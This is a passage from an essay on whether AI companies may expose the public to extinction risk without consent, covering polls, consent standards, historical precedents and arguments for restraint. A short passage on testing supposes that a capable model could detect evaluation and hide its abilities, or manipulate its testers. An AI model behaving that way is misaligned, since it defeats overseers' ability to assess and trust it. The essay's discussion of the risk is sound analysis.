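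### An informed electorate or a world majority

In 2025, Olle Häggström accepted Sven Ove Hansson's argument that medical consent does not carry over to large engineering projects, but he argued that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". This is partly because even a success would wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society. He wants elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it, and he thinks no such elections take place at present.

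In 2026, Häggström proposed a higher standard, the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. Americans are about 4% of the people alive, and Americans and Chinese together are about 21%. If all of them consented after an exemplary campaign, that might meet the 2025 standard in those two countries, but it would fall far short of the 2026 standard.

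Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority is or whether children count towards it. Nearly a third of the world's people are under eighteen, so if a solid majority means 60% of everyone alive and only adults can vote, about 86% of adults would have to say yes. Presumably he means a majority of those able to answer.

Häggström rejects unanimity because it would amount to a blanket prohibition, but a critic could say the same of the world majority he proposes. No institution can hold a global referendum, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so the proposal would rule out superintelligence for years, perhaps decades, whatever people thought of it. The objection is fair, but the prohibition would apply only to building superintelligence, and companies could still update their chatbots without a vote. Governments could also approximate a world vote with a treaty that many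 countries put to their own voters.

Others doubt that collective consent makes sense for changes this big. Humanity never consented to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and most people are glad that both happened. But farming spread over thousands of years through many people's choices, and those who disliked it could often go on hunting for generations. No early farmer thought that farming had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on Earth. The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent, since it ruined many people who had no say in it. It turned out well for their descendants, which is a reason to want AI's benefits, but it is a poor model for how to treat the people living through the change.

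A citizens' assembly could help with the problem of information. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence over several weekends and made recommendations, and the whole electorate then voted. An assembly on AI could question both developers and their critics. Its members would know far more than typical poll respondents, and their conclusions would be evidence of what informed people think, although members might defer to whichever experts seemed most respectable, and a few months might be too short to master the subject. The other eight billion people would not have consented unless they could accept or reject the result.

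### Strong public buy-in

The demand for public agreement also appears in the best-known recent call for a ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

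The list of signatories is unusually mixed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures, about one for every 61,000 people in the world. A petition can show that a demand has unexpected supporters, but not how many people read it and declined to sign.

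The Statement requires both conditions, which makes it stricter in one way than Häggström's proposals. A majority willing to take the risk could not lift the prohibition while scientists still thought the technology unsafe, which would protect the minority. The public could also reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because people didn't want to live in a world run by machines.

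"Buy-in" is a looser word than "consent" and might mean a referendum, a treaty, a run of favourable polls or the absence of protest. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI policy, dismissed the statement as too vague to put into practice. He has a point, because a legislator could not tell from it when the prohibition should end. Defenders can reply that a two-line statement is meant to show how many people agree on a direction, and that laws usually come later and are longer.

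Another objection is that scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built one, in which case the prohibition would never end. Engineers sometimes establish that a design is safe before anyone uses it, by testing smaller versions and understanding why they work. Whether they can do this for superintelligence is a technical question, but anyone who thinks they can't has a good reason to oppose building it.

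### What people told the pollsters

Until there is a vote, opinion polls are the main evidence of what the public wants, and most of the good ones are American. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

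The result doesn't seem to depend much on which answers are offered. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which people could also say they weren't sure. 63% still said "too quickly", while only 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow, and 16% weren't sure. The two polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who are content with the present pace hold that view less firmly than people who are uneasy about it.

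A person can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If the government guaranteed him a good income, he might be content with the pace while still facing the same risk of extinction.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, is more relevant. When asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents said they were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% were not. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is probably true, but "could potentially" covers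 even very small risks. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand and someone who puts it at one in two might both choose "somewhat concerned".

When the same people had to say which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. So many of the 73% who worry about survival may be thinking of terrorists or dictators. This affects what people would consider an adequate safeguard, but it makes little difference to the question of consent if the company that builds the model creates both dangers.

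Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people in a separate CBS News poll also wanted to slow development but not stop it. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% did the reverse. Safety is the easy answer to that question, so it is more informative that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

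How a pollster recruits people can affect the results even more than the questions do. Roser leaves out surveys that anyone can volunteer for, citing one in which 20% of Americans under thirty agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, and its March survey reached 1,397 adults.

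Even a perfect sample records opinions that may soon change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, and 61% are now. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups have seen the same technology arrive, but liberals may have followed the evidence more closely, or may distrust AI more because Donald Trump favours it. If the second explanation is right, some of them might change their minds again under a different president without learning anything new about AI.

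### The number that pollsters leave out

None of these questions includes a probability, so polls about whether people are "concerned" or think the pace is "too fast" can't show whether the public accepts a 1% risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Greg Colbourn, in a reply to plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), quotes the institute's polling as finding that only 5% backed fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, but its results are similar to those of pollsters with no such interest. Its survey doesn't show how much risk people would accept either, because "proven" could mean anything from a few reassuring tests to certainty.

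Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts how likely and how harmful 18 risks were, including the collapse of civilisation. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted to slow AI development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the dangers, while only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to technology companies. The experts may not be typical, since the researchers wrote to 8,000 to get these 120, offering each a $50 gift card. The researchers did not ask how large a risk people would accept.

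Respondents to the informal poll that Zvi Mowshowitz cited did give a number, and a majority set their limit below 1%, but an informal poll is weak evidence. A better survey would have a random sample of people choose among several possible futures, each with a stated risk, benefit and delay. It would need to explain small probabilities carefully, because many people answer questions about one in a thousand and one in a million in much the same way. It should also have separate questions about the risk people would accept for themselves and the risk they think a company may impose on others, since someone might accept a 2% risk for herself and still deny that Sam Altman may take it for her.

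Even the best survey wouldn't be a vote, because respondents don't expect to decide anything and nobody has to abide by the result. Polls are therefore better evidence that collective consent is missing than that it exists. A developer who claims that the public has accepted the present pace has to explain why 64% of Americans call it too fast, but campaigners can't claim the same poll as a public mandate to stop it.

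### What the rest of the world thinks

A global vote on AI could turn out differently from an American one. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found a similar split, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Because nearly six in ten people live in Asia, Häggström's world majority might be easier to win than an American one, and an American who demands a global vote because she expects a "no" could get a "yes".

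This prediction calls for caution. Ipsos has usually asked whether products and services that use AI make people excited or nervous, and a farmer can be excited about an app that diagnoses crop disease while knowing nothing about the risk of extinction. Ipsos also interviews people online, so its respondents in poorer countries are mainly city dwellers with more education than their neighbours. The sample is least likely to include people who would share the danger without having used the products.

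### Whether electing a government is enough

Developers could argue more simply that Americans elect a president and a Congress, who could have stopped frontier AI and chose not to. People don't vote on each power station or vaccine, and few feel wronged when officials decide such things. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. An elected leader has therefore made a decision and publicly given his reason for it.

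The argument has some force. Although 67% of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, an elected government may do unpopular things, and voters can replace it. A more serious weakness is that people choose between candidates who hold positions on hundreds of subjects. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found, weeks before the November midterm elections, that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one. A voter who wants a slowdown, but distrusts both parties and cares more about the price of food, cannot express that preference on a ballot paper.

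AI came up in the midterm campaigns, mainly because of data centres that companies want to build. That gave some voters a say about noise, water and electricity in their own district. These campaigns were very different from the elections Häggström has in mind, in which candidates would have had to state what risk of extinction they would tolerate.

Failing to forbid something is also different from authorising it. If parliament has never considered whether people may keep tigers, a tiger owner has broken no law, but he can't claim that the nation agreed to the risk. On AI, Congress is somewhere between the two, since its members have heard the warnings and debated bills without passing one. At most, then, American voters have given weak and revocable permission through the people they elected. Most gave it knowing little about the danger, and they could give it only for themselves.

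### Foreigners, children and people not yet born

An American majority can't consent on behalf of a farmer in Kenya. Her own government might be able to consent for her by signing a treaty that allowed frontier AI under agreed conditions, and states often accept risks for their citizens this way. In *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response, Aguirre (2026) says that world leaders at the United Nations called in September for reining in the race to superintelligence. He welcomed their calls but wanted practical solutions. The speeches aren't binding, but they are evidence against the idea that foreign governments have quietly agreed to the risk.

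A United Nations vote would not be the same as a world majority either, because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and two-thirds of the members could in theory represent less than a tenth of the world's people. Many of the governments voting also never won a fair election. If such a government accepts a risk in return for access to the technology, its citizens' consent consists of little more than a leader's signature. A treaty would still be better than none, because their country could at least bargain over the terms.

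Children raise a different problem, because leaving them out of the vote could change the result. In the earlier example, a launch adds 20 years to everyone's life if it succeeds and kills everyone if it fails. At a 30% risk of failure, an adult with 35 years left could expect 0.7 × 55 = 38.5 years and so would gain from the launch, but a child with 65 years left could expect only 0.7 × 85 = 59.5 and would lose. If adults voted purely in their own interest, a majority might approve a gamble that was bad for almost every child.

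Most parents would not vote like that. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested that parents should cast extra votes for their children. This would give the young more weight if parents used the votes as their children's trustees. It would also give a couple with four children three times the votes of a childless couple, who may care about the future of humanity just as much. Lowering the voting age to sixteen would be less contentious and help a little, but ten-year-olds would still depend on other people's goodwill.

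Nobody can ask people who will be born in a hundred years for their consent. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for them, and a similar official could question AI developers, publish objections and remind voters of future people's interests. The official could not consent for them, though, because they have never met and future people can't dismiss someone who represents them badly today. Even if a majority now accepted the risk and that settled the matter for everyone alive, the majority would still need a reason for endangering everything that might come later.

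### Who was asked before

Humanity has little experience of asking everyone's permission to take a risk, even when scientists thought the whole planet might be in danger. Before the Trinity test of 1945, the Manhattan Project's leaders had the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller study whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that burning nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. The people building the bomb judged the danger themselves and did not ask anyone else's permission.

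The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, always insisted that the reaction was impossible, so the story may be confused. If Compton did set such a limit, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The war and the project's secrecy explain why he didn't consult them, but don't justify imposing his limit on them.

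Häggström sees a similarity between the physicists' 1946 report, which called for further work, and the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 report concludes that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and adds that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model without the excuse of war or secrecy. However, it had far more evidence about weaker models than the physicists had about weaker atomic bombs, and it turned out to be right.

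CERN, the European physics laboratory, was much more open about the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that the collider would create a tiny black hole or another exotic object and destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned two safety studies, which appeared in 2003 and 2008. Five physicists, most of whom worked at CERN, wrote the second study. A committee of outside scientists reviewed it, and CERN published it. The main argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Critics answered that anything a cosmic ray created would fly off into space, while something the collider created might stay. The physicists replied that very dense stars would have trapped such objects, and those stars still exist.

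The governments of CERN's member states had approved and paid for the collider, so elected politicians were responsible for it, but no one held a vote on the risk. Two objectors sued in Hawaii in 2008, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court later held that their fear was too speculative to count as an injury. The objectors could take their complaint to a judge, unlike the public in 1945, but no court decided how much risk was too much.

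The lack of a vote on the collider is easier to accept because hardly any physicists thought it was dangerous. Toby Ord and two co-authors pointed out in 2010 that when a safety report puts a risk at less than one in a billion, the chance that the report contains a mistake may be much higher than that. Still, the physicists could rely on a natural experiment that had run for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable evidence, since no superintelligence has ever existed, and some of them put the danger above one in ten. If the collider's designers had said that, it is hard to imagine the member states letting them switch it on.

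The most successful objection was to SCoPEx, the least dangerous of these projects. This was a Harvard plan to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The researchers wanted to learn whether people could cool the Earth by scattering particles that reflect sunlight. They planned a first flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing any dust. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that the organisers had arranged it without talking to the Saami, Swedish civil society or the Swedish government.

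The Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, called off the flight at the end of March. Harvard's advisory committee had recommended a pause so the researchers could consult people in Sweden. The experiment never flew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The Saami objected to what the balloon test might lead to, a technology that could alter the weather over the whole planet and that the world might be unable to safely stop using. Nobody thought the balloon itself would hurt them. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhuman AI, because either could affect virtually everyone. Supporters of the research can fairly complain that a small group blocked a harmless test whose results might have helped billions of people, including people in hot countries. Nobody asked those people about the cancellation, and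 the Saami Council had no more right than Harvard to decide for them.

It succeeded because the researchers needed a launch site, and the site's owner, a Swedish state-owned company, had reason to care about public opinion in Sweden. AI developers need land, electricity and chips, so others can obstruct them too. But when a town refuses a data centre, it usually goes to another town, and the residents who refused it face the same risk from the finished model without gaining the local tax revenue.

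## From unconsented risk to a duty of restraint

The residents who turned away a data centre still have a complaint against the company that built it in the next town. Turned into an argument about what the company must do, the complaint has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing ever more capable AI at the present pace exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Almost none of the people exposed have consented, either one by one or through a fair collective decision.
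3. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, unless something else is enough to justify it.
4. At present, nothing else is enough.
5. So developers must not go on until the risk stops being serious, the people exposed agree to it, or a sufficient justification turns up.

Unlike the prudence argument, this one applies even to a developer who would happily take the gamble himself.

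The lack of consent is the easiest premise to establish, but it does little by itself to establish a duty of restraint, since people may use toasters without their neighbours' consent to the risk of fire. Most of the dispute is about whether something other than consent can justify imposing the risk. A developer who says publicly that the industry should slow down can hardly claim that the present pace is the safest way to get the benefits of AI. But he might argue that people would be in even more danger if he stopped, because someone worse would take his place.

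The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who studied AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepts nearly all of the argument but works for a frontier developer anyway. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify building it. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it otherwise.

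### What restraint would involve

The conclusion applies to work that seriously increases the risk. A company could accept this conclusion and still sell its existing models, fix their faults and study how to make later ones safe. Restraint on the dangerous work could take several forms.

| Form of restraint | What the company does | What would end it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Trains no more capable models | Nothing planned in advance | Gives up the benefits even if the danger turns out to be small |
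| Delaying | Waits for a set time and spends it on safety research | A date | The date may come before the research succeeds |
| Proving safety first | Goes ahead only after showing that the risk is below a limit | Good enough evidence | Nobody yet knows how to produce it for superintelligence |
| Seeking authorisation | Asks the people at risk, through votes or treaties | Their agreement | No institution can yet answer for the whole world |

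Delay alone doesn't meet the objection. If research halved a 10% risk every year, a company that waited two years would still impose a 2.5% risk on people who had not agreed to it. A company that proved its system safe would not need to ask anyone, just as toaster makers don't, but only authorisation could permit a risk that was still serious.

A duty of restraint that applied only to releases might come too late. Companies usually test a model before they release it, but Häggström points out that the testers have to run the model to do so. If it is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers are the first people it could manipulate.

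### The people who would take the gamble

A man with motor neurone disease may have two years to live. If AI could find a cure in eighteen months, he might accept a 10% risk of human extinction, and he can fairly point out that nobody asked him to consent to a delay. Whether developers proceed or delay, some people's survival will depend on a decision they had no part in.

Defenders of restraint can reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference with two rescues. In one, you are driving to save five people from the tide and have to leave someone elsewhere to die. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible. A developer who holds back leaves the sick man with a disease the developer didn't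 cause, while one who goes ahead may kill the man's daughter.

This distinction still allows some dangerous rescues. Ambulances speed, and occasionally one kills a pedestrian on the way to a patient. People accept this because the extra risk is tiny, the drivers are trained, and anyone might need an ambulance one day. They would not accept it if an ambulance trip had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in town.

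A government that bans the work is stopping others from helping, which goes further than withholding its own help. Suppose a friend is driving to you with medicine and a policeman stops him. If you die, the policeman seems partly responsible. But if your friend was taking a short cut through a school playground, the policeman was right to stop him, and you have no complaint. Similarly, the sick man has a strong claim that nobody should keep a harmless cure from him, but it is doubtful that he has any claim to a cure that endangers people who have not agreed to the risk.

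Medicine has faced a small version of this conflict. Pig organs could save patients who would otherwise die waiting for a human donor, but a pig virus might adapt to the patient and spread to other people. In 1998 the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and several colleagues called for a moratorium until the public had debated the matter, because a patient can consent only to his own risk. American regulators instead allowed trials under conditions that included monitoring patients for life. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man, David Bennett, a pig's heart that turned out to carry a pig virus. He died two months later, and there is no sign that the virus spread to anyone else. The regulators' compromise was reasonable for a danger that doctors could monitor one patient at a time, but it would be much less reasonable for an AI system that might escape everyone's control at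 once.

Some philosophers don't think the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself. James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who goes to drown his cousin, finds the boy already drowning and watches. The one who watches seems no better. The example is less damaging to the distinction than it looks, since both men want the child dead, and neither AI developers nor their critics want anyone dead. But someone who agrees with Rachels has to compare the expected deaths from haste and from delay, as Nick Bostrom does in his models. Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research. In Bostrom's models, whether waiting is better depends on how quickly the research reduces the risk.

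Even if the sick man has no claim to a dangerous cure, he can object to waiting longer than the danger requires. People who want restraint owe him a clear condition for ending it and support for research that doesn't need superintelligence, such as using existing models to look for drugs.

Restraint can also do harm. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into military projects with less oversight. Governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce a pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and in some circumstances they might be reasons for a government not to impose one. They do little to excuse an individual company, which can stop its own most dangerous work without police powers.

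### Someone else will build it

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Any of the companies could in theory have slowed down that afternoon, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that their proposals depended on acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. Competition, the profit motive and President Trump all stood in the way.

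Dario Amodei's reason for continuing is mainly about other countries. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone might persuade them to stop. By December he was willing to back a pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He still warned against the United States delaying alone.

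Häggström suspects that, besides fearing that a rival will do it anyway, companies want to get there first for humanity's sake, are confident that they can handle the danger, and face commercial pressure. The wish to get there first has a long history. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought the race would go better with its own company in it, and each added another competitor. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", but this leaves out his own role in raising billions of dollars to make it possible.

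Stuart Russell gives a more sympathetic account of the chief executives. He reports that they would like to stop, but that investors would fire them if they stopped alone. The threat of firing may not apply to all of them, since the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board makes it hard for investors to dismiss Amodei. Russell also says that competitors would quickly take the place of a company that stopped (Bove), which applies to Anthropic as much as to any other company.

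Philosophers call this the problem of *replaceability*. If somebody else would do the same harm in your place, your refusal seems to achieve nothing. But companies are rarely perfect substitutes for one another. If one of the five companies in the earlier example, each with an independent 2% risk, stopped and the others carried on as before, the total risk would fall from 9.6% to 7.8%, which means almost 150 million fewer expected deaths. For the total to return to 9.6%, each of the other four would have to raise its risk from 2% to 2.5%. This could happen if they hired the company's staff, or if they cut more corners once a careful competitor had gone. A company that appeals to replaceability needs some evidence that its exit would raise the others' risk by that much.

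The objection is more persuasive if only one company will build the first superintelligence and the risk depends on which one does. A company that would build it at a 10% risk, while its only rival would build it at 20%, can argue that it makes everyone safer by staying in the race. That would be a real justification, like the space agency's reason for trying to deflect the asteroid. But competition can cancel this advantage. If each company has an even chance of winning, and competition raises the rival's risk from 20% to 30%, the overall risk is 20%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. Every company also has a motive to believe that it is the careful one.

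Carlsmith feels worse about a situation in which Anthropic doesn't exist than about the present one. He admits that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead. He also notes that people can misuse the argument, for example when they mostly want to be involved.

Häggström likens the companies' behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected. If Russell has understood the chief executives correctly, their situation is more hopeful, because they would prefer to stop if everyone else did. They would then need only an assurance that the others had stopped, which inspections might provide. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do.

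Carlsmith is worried because some developers say they would go ahead regardless. An offer to stop if everyone stops wouldn't restrain them, which is partly why he doesn't think Anthropic must shut down alone. An enforceable law or treaty might, and he supports using one to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

A company that justifies itself by its rivals' behaviour is therefore obliged to be safer than they are, to work for an agreement that would remove its excuse, and to keep to that agreement if one comes. Amodei has proposed denying advanced chips to authoritarian states, which he thinks could give democracies a buffer of a few years to "spend" on building AI more carefully. If a company had that buffer and used it to go faster, it could no longer blame China. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop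 out of the race whatever the others do, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### Who has to prove what

Some sceptics think that AI developers are like a man who tries to kill his neighbours with a curse, which puts them in no danger however sincerely he believes in it. They argue that nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, and that a frightening story about one is not an imposed risk. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson put ChatGPT's death toll at zero. He asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached, say, 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that the public would stop listening if experts called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure.

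But a new type of airliner has no record of crashes either, and regulators don't conclude that the danger is speculative. Before any passengers board, the manufacturer must show that a failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, usually about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, made a similar comparison to Huamani and Chan, saying that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures.

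Putting the burden of proof on critics can cause serious harm. When public health experts warned in 1925 about adding lead to petrol, the industry's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, replied that the companies would stop if somebody showed an actual danger to the public. Researchers took decades to do so, while people breathed the lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

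Russell wants AI developers to meet a standard more like the one for airliners. The Standard's *AI risks* reports that he has asked for "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm. The journalist Tanit Koch illustrates what this might mean with two figures. People accept a one-in-a-million risk of a nuclear meltdown each year, and Russell suggests a limit of around one in 100 million for extinction. Some chief executives put the risk of extinction at one in ten, which is ten million times Russell's limit.

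Häggström doesn't think the companies' present tests could show that a model is safe. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A clever enough model might also notice that it was being tested and hide its abilities, so testers would need to know that the model was honest before they could trust a result meant to show its safety. He grants that no release so far has caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mainly to the models' limited abilities.

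Demanding too much proof can also do harm, and Aaronson's example is nuclear power. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain that they were protecting humanity, and regulators kept adding to the cost of making reactors safe. In his view, countries burned more coal and gas as a result, which brought on the present climate crisis. Russell's limit could do similar harm through delay. If research halved the risk every year, getting from one in ten to his limit of one in 100 million would take about 23 years. If it cut the risk by 10% a year, it would take about 150. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take ten years at the faster rate and 66 at the slower one. For a patient, the choice of limit could matter more than who has to prove that the developer has met it.

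It seems fair to divide the burden of proof. Someone who claims that an activity could kill everyone should first give a reason that informed people take seriously, since otherwise anyone could block any activity by imagining a disaster. AI developers have largely met this requirement for their critics. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023, so they can hardly ask the public to prove that the danger is real.

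### Printing presses and radios

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars and radio on the world, and by what right anyone would take AI away from people who now want it. He is responding to critics who want a pause but think little of the technology's abilities. He says he would be less confused if they said openly that Europe should have held back the printing press to avoid its religious wars, and that someone should have held back radio to stop Hitler.

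This is a good reply to people whose only complaint is that AI will disrupt their lives. A rule that forbade every upheaval without the world's consent would have forbidden most of the inventions they rely on. It is a weaker reply to people who fear extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. The religious wars killed millions, but the survivors gradually learned to live with people who read different books. Societies have often made technology safer in the same terrible way, after it had hurt someone. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe.

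A precedent may also show only that somebody did something wrong and wasn't stopped. The companies that sold leaded petrol never asked the people who breathed its fumes, and hardly anyone now cites them as an example to follow. Humanity has also held some technologies back. Aaronson mentions that engineers might have used nuclear explosions to redirect rivers or deflect asteroids, and that governments decided in the 1960s, partly through the test ban treaty, not to make such uses normal. He thought GPT was different because nuclear weapons kill millions of people and chatbots had killed nobody. He agrees that nothing else is relevant if AI is likely to wipe out humanity, so he and the people who want to stop AI development disagree mostly about how likely that is.

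### Two per cent, thirty-five times

Aaronson originally defined the Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. He thought his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström's broader version covers everything that continued AI development might bring. A Faust parameter means little unless we know what the person would get in return, because a mother might refuse any risk for a theory of quantum gravity but accept 2% for a cure for her son's leukaemia.

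The name is apt because Faust's bargain harms other people. He stakes only his own soul, but in Goethe's version Gretchen, the young woman he seduces, dies, as do her mother, brother and baby, while Faust goes to heaven. A 2% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and Aaronson can accept that risk only for himself. He offered his number as a confession about himself, and did not claim that it permitted OpenAI to impose the same risk on anyone else.

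Anyone who shared Häggström's limit would still need to know what it applied to. He warns against applying it to each release separately, because the risk accumulates across releases. If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 35 releases at 2% each, this is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

| Number of releases | Chance of survival at 2% each | Chance of survival at 0.1% each |
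|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

For the total risk over 35 releases to stay within 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they may not be, because successive models have a lot in common. If the danger depended on a single unknown fact, such as whether present training methods produce systems that turn on people, then 34 safe releases would be some evidence that the 35th was safe, and the total risk could be far below 51%. That evidence is less reassuring if each model is more capable than the last, because the safety of weaker models doesn't establish that a stronger one is safe.

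A limit on total risk also requires someone to add up the risk from every company. If the limit for the whole world were 2%, OpenAI could not tell whether its next model would exceed it without knowing how much risk Google and DeepSeek had already added. If each company followed only its own limit, their combined risk could still go far beyond 2%. The companies would need to share one limit, and someone outside them would need the power to refuse a release once that limit had been reached.
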